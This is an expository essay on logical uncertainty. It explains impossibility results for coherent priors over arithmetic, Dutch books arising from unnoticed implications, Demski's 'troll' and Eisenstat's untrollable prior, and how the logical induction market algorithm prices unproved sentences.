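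A self-referential sentence shows why. Let Pₙ(A) be the program's nth estimate of the probability of A, and let P(A) be the limit of these estimates. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence U equivalent to "for every m there is an n > m with Pₙ(U) < 0.01". Since the estimates are computable, U is a Π₂ sentence.

Suppose U is false. Then after some stage m, every estimate for U is at least 0.01, so P(U) is at least 0.01. But "every estimate for U after stage m is at least 0.01" is a true Π₁ sentence, so it has probability 1. It implies "not U", so "not U" also has probability 1 and P(U) is 0. This is a contradiction, so U must be true. Infinitely many of its estimates are then below 0.01, so their limit can't be above 0.01. The reasoner ends up at least 99% sure that a true sentence is false, and replacing 0.01 with a smaller number makes the error worse.

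U is an artificial sentence, and the proof doesn't show that such a reasoner would be wrong about prime numbers. But it does rule out a coherent, limit-computable prior that assigns probability 1 to every true Π₁ sentence and never assigns a very low probability to a true Π₂ sentence. Demski's prior assigns some true Π₁ sentences a probability below 1, including the consistency of PA. Hutter's prior is not limit-computable, and Garrabrant and colleagues reject it for this reason in *Logical Induction*, citing Sawin and Demski.

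### From undefinable to uncomputable

In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) investigate which assumptions make probabilities inaccessible. They start from the philosopher Hilary Putnam's proposal that a logic of scientific reasoning should use a language rich enough for science and assign probabilities that are in some sense accessible. They take the first requirement to mean that the language includes arithmetic. They take the second to mean ideally that a program can calculate the probabilities, and at minimum that a formula of arithmetic can define them.

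A framework that Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982 adds empirical terms, as in "the nth swan is white", to the language of arithmetic, and considers only models whose numbers are the ordinary natural numbers. Every truth of arithmetic therefore has probability 1, and the reasoner is uncertain only about the empirical facts.

Mercier and colleagues use Tarski's theorem to prove that no formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities. If one could, there would be a definable function g such that g(A, n) is a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of the probability P(A). A true sentence of arithmetic has probability 1, and a false one has probability 0 because its negation is true. So the formula "x encodes a sentence of arithmetic, and for every n, g(x, n) is within 2⁻ⁿ of 1" would hold of exactly the numbers that encode true sentences. Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic holds of exactly those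 numbers.

Being undefinable is much worse than being uncomputable. The language of arithmetic can describe any program and express that its estimates converge, so every limit-computable assignment is definable. Even a program that may revise its estimates forever therefore cannot converge to an undefinable assignment.

Gaifman and Snir knew about this difficulty. They proposed calling the probabilities definable if a formula defines them for simple empirical sentences, such as "the third swan is white and the fifth is not", whose probabilities determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that these sentences use arithmetic only to number the swans, so there would be no reason to include the rest of arithmetic. The objection is decisive for a reasoner who is uncertain about arithmetic itself, because such a reasoner needs the probabilities that Gaifman and Snir leave out.

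The first assumption to give up is that every model has the same domain, the ordinary numbers. Only the theorems of PA then have to get probability 1, and not all the truths of arithmetic. But this makes no difference if the reasoner keeps Gaifman's condition. Mercier and colleagues show that the condition alone forces every arithmetical sentence to have probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The proof extends the argument about Goldbach's conjecture to sentences with more quantifiers:

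- Take "some x has Q", where a program can test for Q. If the sentence is true, PA proves it by giving an example, so its probability is 1. If it is false, PA refutes Q(0), Q(1) and so on. Each finite "or" of these has probability 0, and by Gaifman's condition so does the whole sentence.
- If A has the right value, so does "not A", because its probability is 1 − P(A).
- If R(0), R(1), R(2) and so on all have the right values, so does "some x has R". If one of them is true, the finite "or" that includes it has probability 1. If none is, every finite "or" has probability 0. Gaifman's condition then gives the whole sentence the same value.

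Tarski's theorem therefore applies again. The reasoner also cannot give up Gaifman's condition while keeping the fixed domain, because the fixed domain implies the condition. If the domain contains only the ordinary numbers, "some x has Q" is true in exactly those models in which at least one of Q(0), Q(1), Q(2) and so on is true.

The second assumption to give up is Gaifman's condition itself. This leaves only the two rules of coherence, stated in terms of what PA proves, and allows non-standard models again. A reasoner can now be certain of each of Q(0), Q(1), Q(2) and so on while doubting that every number has Q. In return, its probabilities can be definable.

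Mercier and colleagues construct an example using a method that Solomon Feferman applied to arithmetic in 1960. They start with the theorems of PA and go through all sentences in a fixed order, adding each sentence to the collection unless the collection refutes it, in which case they add its negation. The result is a complete and consistent theory, and giving its members probability 1 and all other sentences 0 is coherent. A program can approximate this assignment by treating each sentence as consistent with the collection until it finds a refutation, and then correcting every choice that depended on the mistake. Each choice eventually stops changing, so the assignment is limit-computable.

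New evidence can't change the probabilities in an assignment of only 0s and 1s, so the next step is to mix several such assignments. For instance, one theory could start from PA and "PA is consistent", and another from PA and "PA is inconsistent". Weighting them 0.9 and 0.1 gives PA's consistency a probability of 0.9. Demski had already shown that coherent, limit-computable probabilities exist, using a prior that doesn't require choosing such weights by hand. Mercier and colleagues add an explanation of why the stronger assumptions fail.

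They don't regard limit-computable probabilities as accessible. At any finite stage, the reasoner doesn't know how far the current estimate is from the limit or whether it is too high or too low. Statisticians also rely on results that hold only in the limit, but they usually know something about how quickly their estimates improve.

Mercier and colleagues then prove that coherent probabilities for PA can't be computable, using a different argument from the one about separators. If a program could calculate P, it could go through all sentences and choose either A or "not A" each time, keeping the joint probability of its choices positive. At least one option always works, and the program can find it by calculating both joint probabilities more and more accurately until one exceeds its possible error. The choices would form a complete and consistent extension of PA that a program can list,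 which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

We can also question the assumption that every theorem gets probability 1. Mercier and colleagues suggest distributing probability over sets of sentences that need not be consistent, and requiring only that a reasoner who has learned both A and "if A then B" be certain of B.

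## Can beliefs respect only the logic a reasoner has worked out?

Coherent credences must respect every logical implication, including those nobody has found. Several philosophers and statisticians have proposed a weaker requirement, that credences respect only the implications the reasoner has worked out.

Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian statistics, raised the problem in 1967 with the example of a bet on a remote digit of pi. To follow his theory fully, a person would have to compute the digit before betting, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether doing so would lead to paradox.

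I. J. Good held that probabilities can change through thinking alone. He called probabilities that change this way *evolving* and later *dynamic*. A chess player already knows where all the pieces are, but may become much more confident that White will win after looking three moves further ahead.

Good also imagined a "Statistician's Stooge", an assistant who withholds information from the statistician. Suppose the stooge picks one of the first trillion digits of pi at random and doesn't reveal its position. The statistician can then coherently have a credence of 0.1 that the digit is 7, because the uncertainty is about which digit the stooge picked. But a reasoner who knows the position has to ignore it to use this method, which violates the principle that credences should reflect all the available evidence. *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane,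 2019) lists this as one of two existing replies to Savage. The other reply limits which combinations of statements must have probabilities.

### A sure loss from an unnoticed implication

Consider two claims about prime numbers:

- A: every whole number from 4 to a million is the average of two different primes.
- B: every even number from 4 to two million is the sum of two primes.

A entails B because if n is the average of the primes p and q, then 2n = p + q. This covers the even numbers from 8 upwards, and the remaining two cases are 4 = 2 + 2 and 6 = 3 + 3.

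Suppose a reasoner hasn't noticed this, and has a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in B. A bookmaker who has noticed it sells the reasoner a ticket for 60 cents that pays a dollar if A is true, and buys from the reasoner a ticket for 50 cents that pays a dollar if B is true. The prices match the reasoner's credences, so both bets look fair to the reasoner. The table also adds up the accuracy penalties for the two credences, again using squared errors.

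| Case | Reasoner's profit | Penalty for 0.6 and 0.5 | Penalty for 0.55 and 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | −$0.10 | 0.41 | 0.405 |
| A false, B true | −$1.10 | 0.61 | 0.505 |
| A and B both false | −$0.10 | 0.61 | 0.605 |
| A true, B false (impossible) | +$0.90 | 0.41 | 0.505 |

The reasoner loses at least 10 cents in every possible case. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*. The penalties lead to a similar result, since credences of 0.55 in both claims are more accurate in all three possible cases.

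It doesn't follow that the reasoner is irrational. Anyone who has seen the result of a race can take money from bettors who haven't, and this shows only that the bettors know less. Dutch books are meant to reveal a fault other than ignorance, because the bookmaker usually needs no information that the bettor lacks. Here the bookmaker needs the proof that A entails B, which the reasoner lacks. But the reasoner could have found this proof by thinking for a minute, whereas nobody can work out the result of a race that way. So the case for calling the reasoner irrational depends on how hard the proof was to find, which the table doesn't show.

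### Constraints that apply only once the reasoner knows them

In a 1967 reply to Savage, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed counting every case that is *personally possible* for the reasoner, meaning one they haven't yet ruled out, even if it is logically impossible. The last row of the table is personally possible for a reasoner who hasn't noticed the implication. The two bets make a profit in that row, so they no longer guarantee a loss. Once the reasoner proves that A entails B, the row no longer counts, and their credence in A must not exceed their credence in B.

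Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, develops this into a general rule that a reasoner's credences should be a weighted average of the truth values in the personally possible cases. Suppose someone has credences in three sentences, A, B and C, where C is "A or B". If the person hasn't worked out how C relates to A and B, there are eight personally possible cases, and any three credences are allowed. For example, C may have a lower credence than A. Once the person works out the relation, four cases remain, and the credence in C must be at least as high as each of the other two and no higher than their sum.

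Sinan Dogramaci objects that such a rule is empty, because for any logical truth, there could be somebody who hasn't worked it out. Pettigrew answers that although there is no logical truth everyone must be certain of, each person must still be certain of whatever is true in every case they haven't ruled out. A teacher who has proved a law many times must be certain of it, while a student halfway through its truth table need not be.

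It is less clear when someone has ruled out a case. The rules of sudoku and the numbers printed in the grid allow only one solution. If learning each rule rules out every grid that breaks it, a player who has read the puzzle has already ruled out every wrong answer and should be certain of the right one. Pettigrew says that anyone who has ruled out all the cases in which a statement is false must realize that they have done so. To keep this reply, he would have to say that the player rules out a wrong grid only by reasoning about it. But he deliberately leaves open how reasoning rules out cases, so his theory doesn't determine which grids remain after ten minutes' work.

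In 2004, Haim Gaifman proposed a more definite limit, under which a reasoner considers only a limited collection of sentences and the inferences available within it. Credences must be coherent with those inferences, but not with everything that follows in Peano arithmetic. If A implies B but that inference isn't available, the reasoner may have credence 0.6 in A and 0.5 in B. The reasoner can later enlarge the collection or add a newly proved constraint. Restricting the collection makes the demands finite, but the reasoner still has to choose what goes in it, and leaving out an awkward sentence can make incoherent credences look coherent. The depth-bounded logics of D'Agostino and colleagues instead limit how deeply suppositions can be nested.

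### What to believe after finding the proof

A reasoner who learns that A entails B must change their credence in A, in B, or in both. Under Pettigrew's rule, the reasoner first assigns weights to all the personally possible cases so that the weights reproduce the old credences. They then remove the cases ruled out by the entailment and rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1. This is ordinary conditioning, except that the reasoner need not have had a credence in what they learned.

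The result depends on the reasoner's earlier credence that A and B are both true, which can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 given credences of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in B. If it is 0.3, the case "A true, B false" has a weight of 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. Removing that case leaves a total of 0.7, so the credence in A falls to 0.3/0.7 and the credence in B rises to 0.5/0.7.

| Old credence that both are true | New credence in A | New credence in B |
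|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The proof always lowers the credence in A and raises the credence in B, but the size of the change depends on a number that the original credences do not determine. Pettigrew's rule permits all three rows.

Learning a logical fact can also support a scientific theory. Astronomers had known for decades about a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit when Einstein showed that his gravitational equations accounted for it. Let H be the equations and E the anomaly. Learning that H entails E rules out the case where H is true and E is false. A physicist already certain of E gives that case no weight, so ruling it out doesn't change their credence in H. The philosopher Daniel Garber therefore treated "H entails E" as a separate statement with its own credence.

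Suppose the physicist gives a weight of 0.3 to H being true and entailing E, 0.1 to H being true without entailing E, 0.2 to H being false but entailing E, and 0.4 to H being false without entailing E. The physicist's credence in H is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. This credence rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6 when the physicist learns that H entails E.

### When it is irrational not to think

If known constraints are the only ones that matter, a reasoner could avoid them by never proving anything. Pettigrew, following Hacking, answers this with a theorem Good published in 1967. According to the theorem, a reasoner who plans to condition on free information can never expect to make worse decisions because of it. If the information might change the decision, the reasoner expects to do better. When getting information takes time or other resources, it is worth getting if the expected improvement is greater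 than the value of those resources.

Suppose a 60-cent ticket pays a dollar if a certain digit of pi is odd, and the reasoner's credence that it is odd is 0.5. A reasoner who doesn't calculate the digit should decline the ticket, which earns nothing. A reasoner who calculates first can buy the ticket only if the digit is odd, and so has a 0.5 chance of making 40 cents. The calculation is therefore worth up to 20 cents. Calculating the thousandth digit costs much less than that, so declining without calculating is a mistake. For the googolth digit, every known method would cost more than 20 cents, so the reasoner should decline without calculating.

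This largely answers Savage. It explains why a logic teacher has less excuse than a beginner for doubting a simple law, and why a being that could reason without effort would have to be logically omniscient. But working out what a calculation is worth also takes thought, and the answer depends on the reasoner's initial credence. Someone who is wrongly 99% sure that the digit is odd would pay at most 0.6 cents for the calculation, because they think it has only a 1% chance of saving them 60 cents.

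### Measuring how incoherent someone is

By contrast, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2012) still treated any violation of the full laws of probability as incoherent, but measured how serious it was. Their measure is the largest loss that a bookmaker can guarantee, relative to the size of the bets. Otherwise, the bookmaker could increase the loss just by making the bets bigger.

They consider several ways to measure the size of the bets. A simple one adds up what the tickets could pay. In the prime-number example, the guaranteed loss is 10 cents on two one-dollar tickets, so the degree of incoherence is 0.1/2 = 0.05. No other combination of bets on A and B gives a higher ratio if the bookmaker relies only on the implication. A reasoner who notices the problem and moves to credences of 0.56 in A and 0.54 in B reduces the degree to 0.01. It falls to 0 if the credence in A is no higher than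 the credence in B.

This measure gives a clear sense in which calculation can improve credences before it settles a question. It also rates a small mismatch as less serious than certainty in a contradiction. In their 2019 slides, Seidenfeld and colleagues describe the measure as a guide for personal uncertainty about logic and mathematics.

When the bookmaker can use all of arithmetic, a reasoner may not know how to become more coherent. Suppose the reasoner's credence that the googolth digit is odd is 0.5. A bookmaker who knew the digit could guarantee that the reasoner loses 50 cents on a one-dollar ticket, so the degree of incoherence is 0.5. Raising the credence to 0.9 reduces the degree to 0.1 if the digit is odd, but increases it to 0.9 if the digit is even. Without knowing the digit, the reasoner can't tell whether to raise or lower the credence. The measure is therefore most useful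 for correcting conflicts that the reasoner has already found.

### How true theorems can mislead

Even a reasoner who updates carefully on every proof can end up with badly misleading credences. Demski shows this in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, where a "troll" chooses which theorems to prove but never says anything false. The simplest version, due mainly to Scott Garrabrant, concerns a reasoner whose credences a program can calculate. They respect the logic of "and", "or" and "not", and never give a theorem a credence of 0. Let X be a sentence with a credence strictly between 0 and 1. The troll can lower it as follows:

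1. The troll finds a theorem Y that the reasoner would consider at most 50% likely if X were true.
2. Since Y is a theorem, "if X then Y" is also a theorem. The troll proves this second theorem to the reasoner, without revealing that Y is true.
3. The reasoner conditions on it, which removes the case "X true, Y false". This case had at least half of X's probability.
4. The cases in which X is false all remain, so the odds of X fall by at least half.
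5. The troll repeats the process with another theorem.

A suitable Y always exists. If every theorem had a conditional credence above 0.5, every refutable sentence would have one below 0.5, because its negation is a theorem. The reasoner's credences would then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do.

If X starts at 0.6, its odds are 3 to 2. One theorem that halves these odds lowers the credence to 0.43, and ten such theorems lower it to about 0.0015. To raise the credence, the troll uses theorems of the form "if not X then Y". The troll can alternate between the two kinds of theorem to push the credence repeatedly towards 0 and back towards 1 for as long as X remains undecided.

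Learning that a claim has a surprising consequence is often a good reason to doubt the claim. For example, the axiom of choice implies that one can divide a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size (the Banach–Tarski theorem). Demski notes that learning this may reasonably lower someone's confidence in the axiom. The troll exploits the same reaction by showing the surprising consequences of X and leaving out those of "not X".

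Trolls are probably rare, but a reasoner could produce the same effect itself by choosing to look for proofs in an unlucky order. A provable sentence could seem almost certainly false until the reasoner sees its proof. Someone at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggested to Demski that the reasoner should take into account how the theorems were selected, as one would with coloured balls that another person had picked out. Demski's *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* sketches a result that rules out some of these defences. The troll doesn't need to halve the odds each time, so it may succeed even if it lacks the computing power to find examples that strong.

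### A prior that resists manipulation

In *An Untrollable Mathematician*, Demski presents Sam Eisenstat's prior, which limits the troll. Eisenstat modified Demski's earlier method, which draws random sentences and discards any that contradict those already kept. His version checks only for contradictions that follow from "and", "or" and "not". A truth table can detect every such contradiction, so a program can calculate the credences to any desired accuracy.

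The main change is in how the reasoner interprets a proof. The reasoner treats the list as the order in which theorems and other facts will come to light. When someone proves "if X then Y", the reasoner conditions on this sentence having come next, not just on its being true. Its credence in X is the chance that X will appear somewhere in the rest of the list.

Suppose the random process draws X with probability 0.02 and "not X" with probability 0.01. As long as neither conflicts with the list, X has at least a 0.02 chance of coming next and "not X" has at least a 0.01 chance, whatever theorems the troll has already shown. So the credence in X stays between 0.02 and 0.99 until the list settles the question. New implications can still change it, but only within this range.

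The credences also converge. Demski's proof considers a large finite set of undecided sentences that will probably settle X before any other sentence does. Once enough theorems have been proved, no new logical relations appear within this set, and theorems about other sentences have very little effect on X. The limit depends only on which sentences are eventually proved, not on their order. If they include all the theorems of PA, the limit is coherent with PA.

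A reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* pointed out that the limits on the troll are weak. The probabilities of drawing each sentence add up to 1, so at most a hundred sentences can have a probability of 0.01 or more. The guarantee allows credence in any other sentence to fall below 1%. A reasoner could protect a few important sentences, but not every instance of a general claim about numbers.

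The computation needed to check for contradictions also grows rapidly with the number of statements. A truth table for 300 independent statements has 2³⁰⁰ rows, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A bounded reasoner may therefore be unable to use the prior exactly, even though it is computable.

### Choosing the credence before the proof

A reasoner can easily work out that the googolth digit of pi is exactly one of the ten possible digits. Hacking's and Pettigrew's rules then require the ten credences to add up to 1, as does Gaifman's if the chosen collection includes these facts. A credence of 0.1 in each digit satisfies this, but so does a credence of 0.99 in 7 with the remaining 0.01 divided among the others. Both sets of credences are coherent with everything the reasoner has proved, although someone who bet according to the second would probably lose badly over many such digits.

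Eisenstat's prior does give a definite answer. If its random process treats the ten digits alike, and the reasoner has learned that exactly one is correct, each digit has probability 0.1 by symmetry. But this answer comes from the choice of random process. Commenters on the illustrated version explain that, under the prior, sentences are expected to keep coming from the same fixed distribution, even after a long run that suggests otherwise. If nine tenths of the computed digits of some other number were 1s, a reasoner using the prior would have no general way of learning to expect another 1.

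*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* looks for a version that draws programs instead of single sentences. Each program prints a possibly infinite list of sentences, so some infinite patterns can have positive probability from the start. The reasoner could then favour a pattern that had held so far, an ability that no rule about respecting known implications provides.

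## How does logical induction put prices on unproved statements?

The rules of Hacking and Pettigrew apply once a reasoner has worked out how two sentences are related. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues object that such rules leave open what to believe before then. They propose treating credences as prices at which the reasoner must trade with a large collection of computer programs. Some of these programs use patterns that the prices don't yet reflect. The credences fail their test if any program could make unlimited profits at limited risk.

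### Theorems, prices and traders

A *deductive process* is a program that outputs a finite set of theorems Dₙ on each day n. Each set includes all the earlier ones. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem that has a PA proof of at most n symbols. Every theorem of PA then appears eventually, but one whose shortest proof has a googol symbols doesn't appear until day googol.

The *price* of a sentence on a given day is a fraction from 0 to 1. If the price of A is 0.3, the reasoner will buy or sell shares in A for 30 cents each. A share is worth a dollar if A is true and nothing if A is false, so the price serves as the reasoner's credence in A. A *market* is an endless sequence that a program can calculate, with one price list for each day.

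A *trader* is a program that produces a strategy each day. The strategy is a formula for how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, given all prices up to and including that day's. A trader is *efficiently computable* if it writes its strategy for day n in a number of steps at most polynomial in n. The number of shares must depend continuously on the prices, so the formulas may combine prices and rational numbers only by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two numbers, and dividing by numbers that are at least 1.

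For example, a trader could compare the prices of A and "not not A". If they differ by d, it buys d shares of the cheaper sentence and sells d shares of the more expensive one. The two sentences have the same truth value, so the trader profits from any price difference without any information about whether A is true or what it means.

### The criterion

A trader's profit depends on which sentences are true, and this may not be known yet. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value the trader's cash and shares in every *plausible world*. A world is plausible on day n if it makes each sentence true or false, obeys the truth tables for "and", "or" and "not", and makes everything in Dₙ true. These requirements are weak enough that a world in which the googolth digit of pi is both odd and even stays plausible until the deductive process has released enough theorems to exclude it.

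Suppose a trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten shares of B at 30 cents, for 5 dollars in total. When the deductive process releases "A or B", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world. The shares are then worth at least 10 dollars, so the trader is at least 5 dollars ahead, even if PA never proves A or B separately.

A trader *exploits* a market if the trader's possible net worths, over all days n and all worlds plausible on day n, have a lower bound but no upper bound. Suppose "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process releases the sentence on day 20, the trader never risks more than 10 dollars and gains 50 cents every day from then on.

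A market meets the *logical induction criterion* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to the deductive process. Such a market is called a *logical inductor*.

The criterion is much weaker than the ban on Dutch books. The bookmaker in the prime-number example needed only one sure profit and could use any theorem to get it. To exploit a market under the logical induction criterion, a trader must find its bets in polynomial time, and its profits must have no upper limit. The criterion is stricter in one respect, because it also counts possible profits. A trader that risks one dollar in total exploits the market if there is no limit to what its shares could be worth in plausible worlds, even if they never pay out.

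### How the algorithm works

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process, a program can calculate prices that meet the criterion.

The algorithm first needs a list of all efficient traders. No program can tell in every case whether another program runs in polynomial time, so the algorithm lists pairs of a program and a polynomial. On day n it runs the program for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program hasn't produced a valid strategy by then, it makes no trade that day. Every efficient trader is on this list, and the trader in place k joins the market on day k.

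Next, the algorithm caps each trader's losses. Suppose a trader has a cap of one dollar and has already lost 60 cents in some plausible world. If its next trade would lose another 80 cents in that world, the algorithm halves the trade, so that its total loss there is one dollar.

This is the only step that uses the released theorems. If a trader with a one-dollar cap buys a share of A for 50 cents, it has 50 cents left in the worlds where A is false. If the deductive process then releases A, those worlds are no longer plausible, and the trader has $1.50 to bet with. If it releases "not A", the trader has only 50 cents. Traders therefore gain or lose influence over prices depending on how accurate their bets are.

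The algorithm then combines all the traders into one. It includes a version of each trader for every whole-dollar cap, and gives the trader in place k with a cap of b dollars a weight of 1/2^(k+b). The weights add up to 1 and the weighted caps add up to 2 dollars, so the combined trader can never lose more than 2 dollars.

Finally, the algorithm searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The trader's total gain over all days is then at most ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 dollar.

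So no efficient trader exploits the market. Suppose the trader in place 5 never risks more than 3 dollars. Its weight is 1/2⁸, or 1/256, so if it gains G dollars after joining, the combined trader gains at least G/256 − 2. The combined trader can't gain more than 1 dollar, so G is at most 3 × 256 = 768. The same argument caps the profits of every other trader with limited risk.

### One day with two sentences

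Suppose that on day 3 the combined trader trades only two sentences, "the googolth digit of pi is odd" and "the googolth digit of pi is 7". If their prices are x and y, the trader buys 0.5 − x shares of the first and x/5 − y shares of the second, where a negative number means selling. In effect, it bets that half the digits are odd and that a fifth of the odd ones are 7s.

The limit on the trader's gains for day 3 is ⅛ of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. At prices of 30 and 20 cents, the trader buys 0.2 shares of "odd" and sells 0.14 shares of "7". The table gives the trader's gain in cents at these prices and at two other pairs of prices. The table includes the impossible combination "7 but not odd" because the algorithm checks every combination of truth values.

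| Truth values | Prices 30 and 20 | Prices 40 and 10 | Prices 50 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| odd, and 7 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 0 |
| odd, not 7 | 16.8 | 6.2 | 0 |
| not odd, not 7 | −3.2 | −3.8 | 0 |
| not odd, but 7 | −17.2 | −5.8 | 0 |

The algorithm rejects the first pair of prices because 16.8 is more than 12.5. It accepts either of the others and uses whichever it reaches first. By day 5 the limit is about 3.1 cents, which also rules out 40 and 10.

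Acceptable prices always exist, by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also gave values to self-referential sentences in Łukasiewicz logic. The proof uses an adjustment that adds to each price the number of shares the trader would buy, counting sales as negative, then replaces results below 0 with 0 and results above 1 with 1. For example, prices of 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.5 and 0.06, then 0.5 and 0.1, where they stay. Repeating the adjustment doesn't always lead to a fixed point, but the theorem guarantees that one exists because the trader's purchases and sales vary continuously with prices. At a fixed point, the trader can be buying only sentences that cost a dollar and selling only sentences that cost nothing, and neither trade can make a profit. The exact prices may be irrational, so the algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds a list that is close enough.

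Without continuity, there might be no acceptable prices. Suppose a trader buys one share of A if the price is below 50 cents and sells one share otherwise. When it buys, it gains more than 50 cents if A is true, and when it sells, it gains at least 50 cents if A is false. Continuity also lets a logical inductor price sentences about its own prices.

### What the criterion guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties from the criterion alone, so every logical inductor has them, not just the one their algorithm produces. They prove most of these properties by describing a trader that would exploit any market without the property. Because the criterion covers every efficient trader, this trader can have facts built into it that nobody knows, such as the day after which a price never rises above 95 cents.

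First, the price of each sentence converges. Suppose the price of A falls below 40 cents and rises above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader can make at least 20 cents each time by buying one share when the price is low and selling it when the price is high. It never owns more than one share, so its risk is limited. A trader that bought 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000 might also profit every time, but its possible losses would have no limit. In the proof, the trader buys and sells gradually as the price moves, which keeps it continuous.

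Prices converge regardless of the order in which theorems appear, so a troll like Demski's can't keep a price swinging forever by choosing which theorems to release, as long as a program makes the choices.

The second property is that the limiting prices are coherent. If the price of a theorem settled at 90 cents, a trader could wait for the deductive process to release the theorem, then buy a share every day and gain 10 cents each time. If A and B can't both be true, and "A or B" settled at less than the sum of their prices, a trader could repeatedly buy a share of "A or B" and sell one share each of A and B. Once the deductive process has ruled out "A and B", the shares cancel out in every plausible world, and the trader keeps the difference in price.

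Demski's random theories also lead to coherent probabilities in the limit. Logical induction's main advantage is that its prices can reflect a pattern long before anyone has proved the individual cases. Suppose a program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but PA can't prove this for all inputs at once. For each n, PA can prove "on input n, the program prints 0, 1 or 2" by tracing the program's run, which may be extremely long. A trader can write down these sentences quickly without running the program. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches one dollar as n grows.

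If the prices of these theorems didn't approach $1, they would be below, say, 90 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy one share at such a price, wait for the deductive process to prove that sentence, make a profit of at least 10 cents, and start again. The same result holds for any series of theorems that a program can list in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

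Prices also come to reflect relationships between sentences that are still undecided. Suppose a program can efficiently list a series of seven-sentence groups, each containing exactly three true sentences. For large n, the prices in the nth group add up to nearly 3 dollars on day n. If they kept adding up to 2.80 dollars, a trader could buy one share of each sentence in a group and eventually gain 20 cents without knowing which three are true.

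### Prices for the digits of pi

Many series have no pattern that an efficient trader can use. Garrabrant and colleagues call a series of decidable sentences *pseudorandom* with frequency p if, in the long run, a proportion p of the sentences is true, both in the whole series and in every infinite subset that an efficient rule can select, even a rule that uses the market's prices. They prove that, for such a series, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches p.

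Let the nth sentence be "digit number 10ⁿ of pi is 7", so the first three sentences are about the 10th, 100th and 1,000th digits. A trader can write the nth sentence easily, because the number 10ⁿ has only n + 1 digits. But the well-known ways of computing that digit of pi take at least about 10ⁿ steps, which eventually exceeds any polynomial in n.

Suppose a tenth of these sentences are true, and no efficient rule can select a group with a different proportion. If the price were below 9 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy at those times. About a tenth of its shares would pay a dollar, so it would receive 10 cents per share on average and gain more than a cent. If the price were above 11 cents infinitely often, another trader could profit by selling. So the prices approach 10 cents. Each sentence's price stays near 10 cents until the market has better information about the digit the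 sentence describes, and it eventually goes to $0 or $1.

The positions must grow quickly for the prices to approach 0.1. If the nth sentence were "the nth digit of pi is 7", a trader would have time to compute the digit on day n, and the prices would approach 0 or 1. Garrabrant and colleagues set the positions with a function that grows far faster than powers of ten and whose fourth value already has too many digits to write out.

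The assumption about frequency is also unproved. When Yuan wrote about the theorem in 2016, nobody had proved even that a tenth of all the digits of pi are 7s. The theorem shows that the market will find the right frequency if there is one, but not that there is one.

In some series, the proportion of true sentences never settles. Suppose the first sentence depends on whether one remote digit of pi is even, the next ten all depend on a second digit, the next hundred on a third, the next thousand on a fourth, and so on. If nobody can predict a digit, 50 cents is a sensible price for every sentence that depends on it. But the sentences in the fourth group are either all true or all false, so after 1,111 sentences the proportion of true ones is either at least 90% or at most 10%. A stronger version of the theorem covers this series by considering only selections spaced widely enough that the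 answer to each sentence is available before the next one comes up. In such selections, half the sentences are true, and the prices approach 50 cents.

### What the guarantees leave out

These results don't constrain the price of any one sentence on any one day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one after its prices are changed on finitely many days, even if, for example, every price is set to 0 on day 23. A trader can make only a limited profit on finitely many days, and the criterion forbids only unlimited profits. It therefore allows a price of 99 cents for "the googolth digit of pi is 7" on day 100 and on each of the next trillion days.

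The algorithm caps each trader's profits, but the cap can be enormous. With a risk of 3 dollars, it is 768 dollars for the trader in place 5 and about 4 × 10³⁰ dollars for a trader in place 97. A useful pattern may therefore have little effect on prices for a long time if the trader that uses it comes late in the list.

Profits can also take a very long time to arrive. Suppose the shortest proof of the nth theorem in a series has 10ⁿ symbols. A trader that owns at most one unproved share at a time buys the sixth theorem on day 6, and the deductive process releases it on day 1,000,000. The process won't release the next theorem the trader can buy until about day 10^1,000,000. Garrabrant and colleagues say they chose such traders to keep their own proofs simple, and that cleverer traders would make money faster.

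No program can calculate in general how long convergence takes. Suppose one could, for any sentence A and any margin, name a day after which the price of A would stay within that margin of a dollar if A were a theorem. We could then decide whether A is a theorem by running two searches at once:

- The first looks for a proof of A. If A is a theorem, this search succeeds.
- The second looks for a day on which the price is still too low, although the named day for that margin has passed. If A isn't a theorem, its price settles below a dollar, so this search succeeds for a small enough margin.

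One of the searches always ends and gives the right answer, but Church and Turing proved that no program can do this for every sentence.

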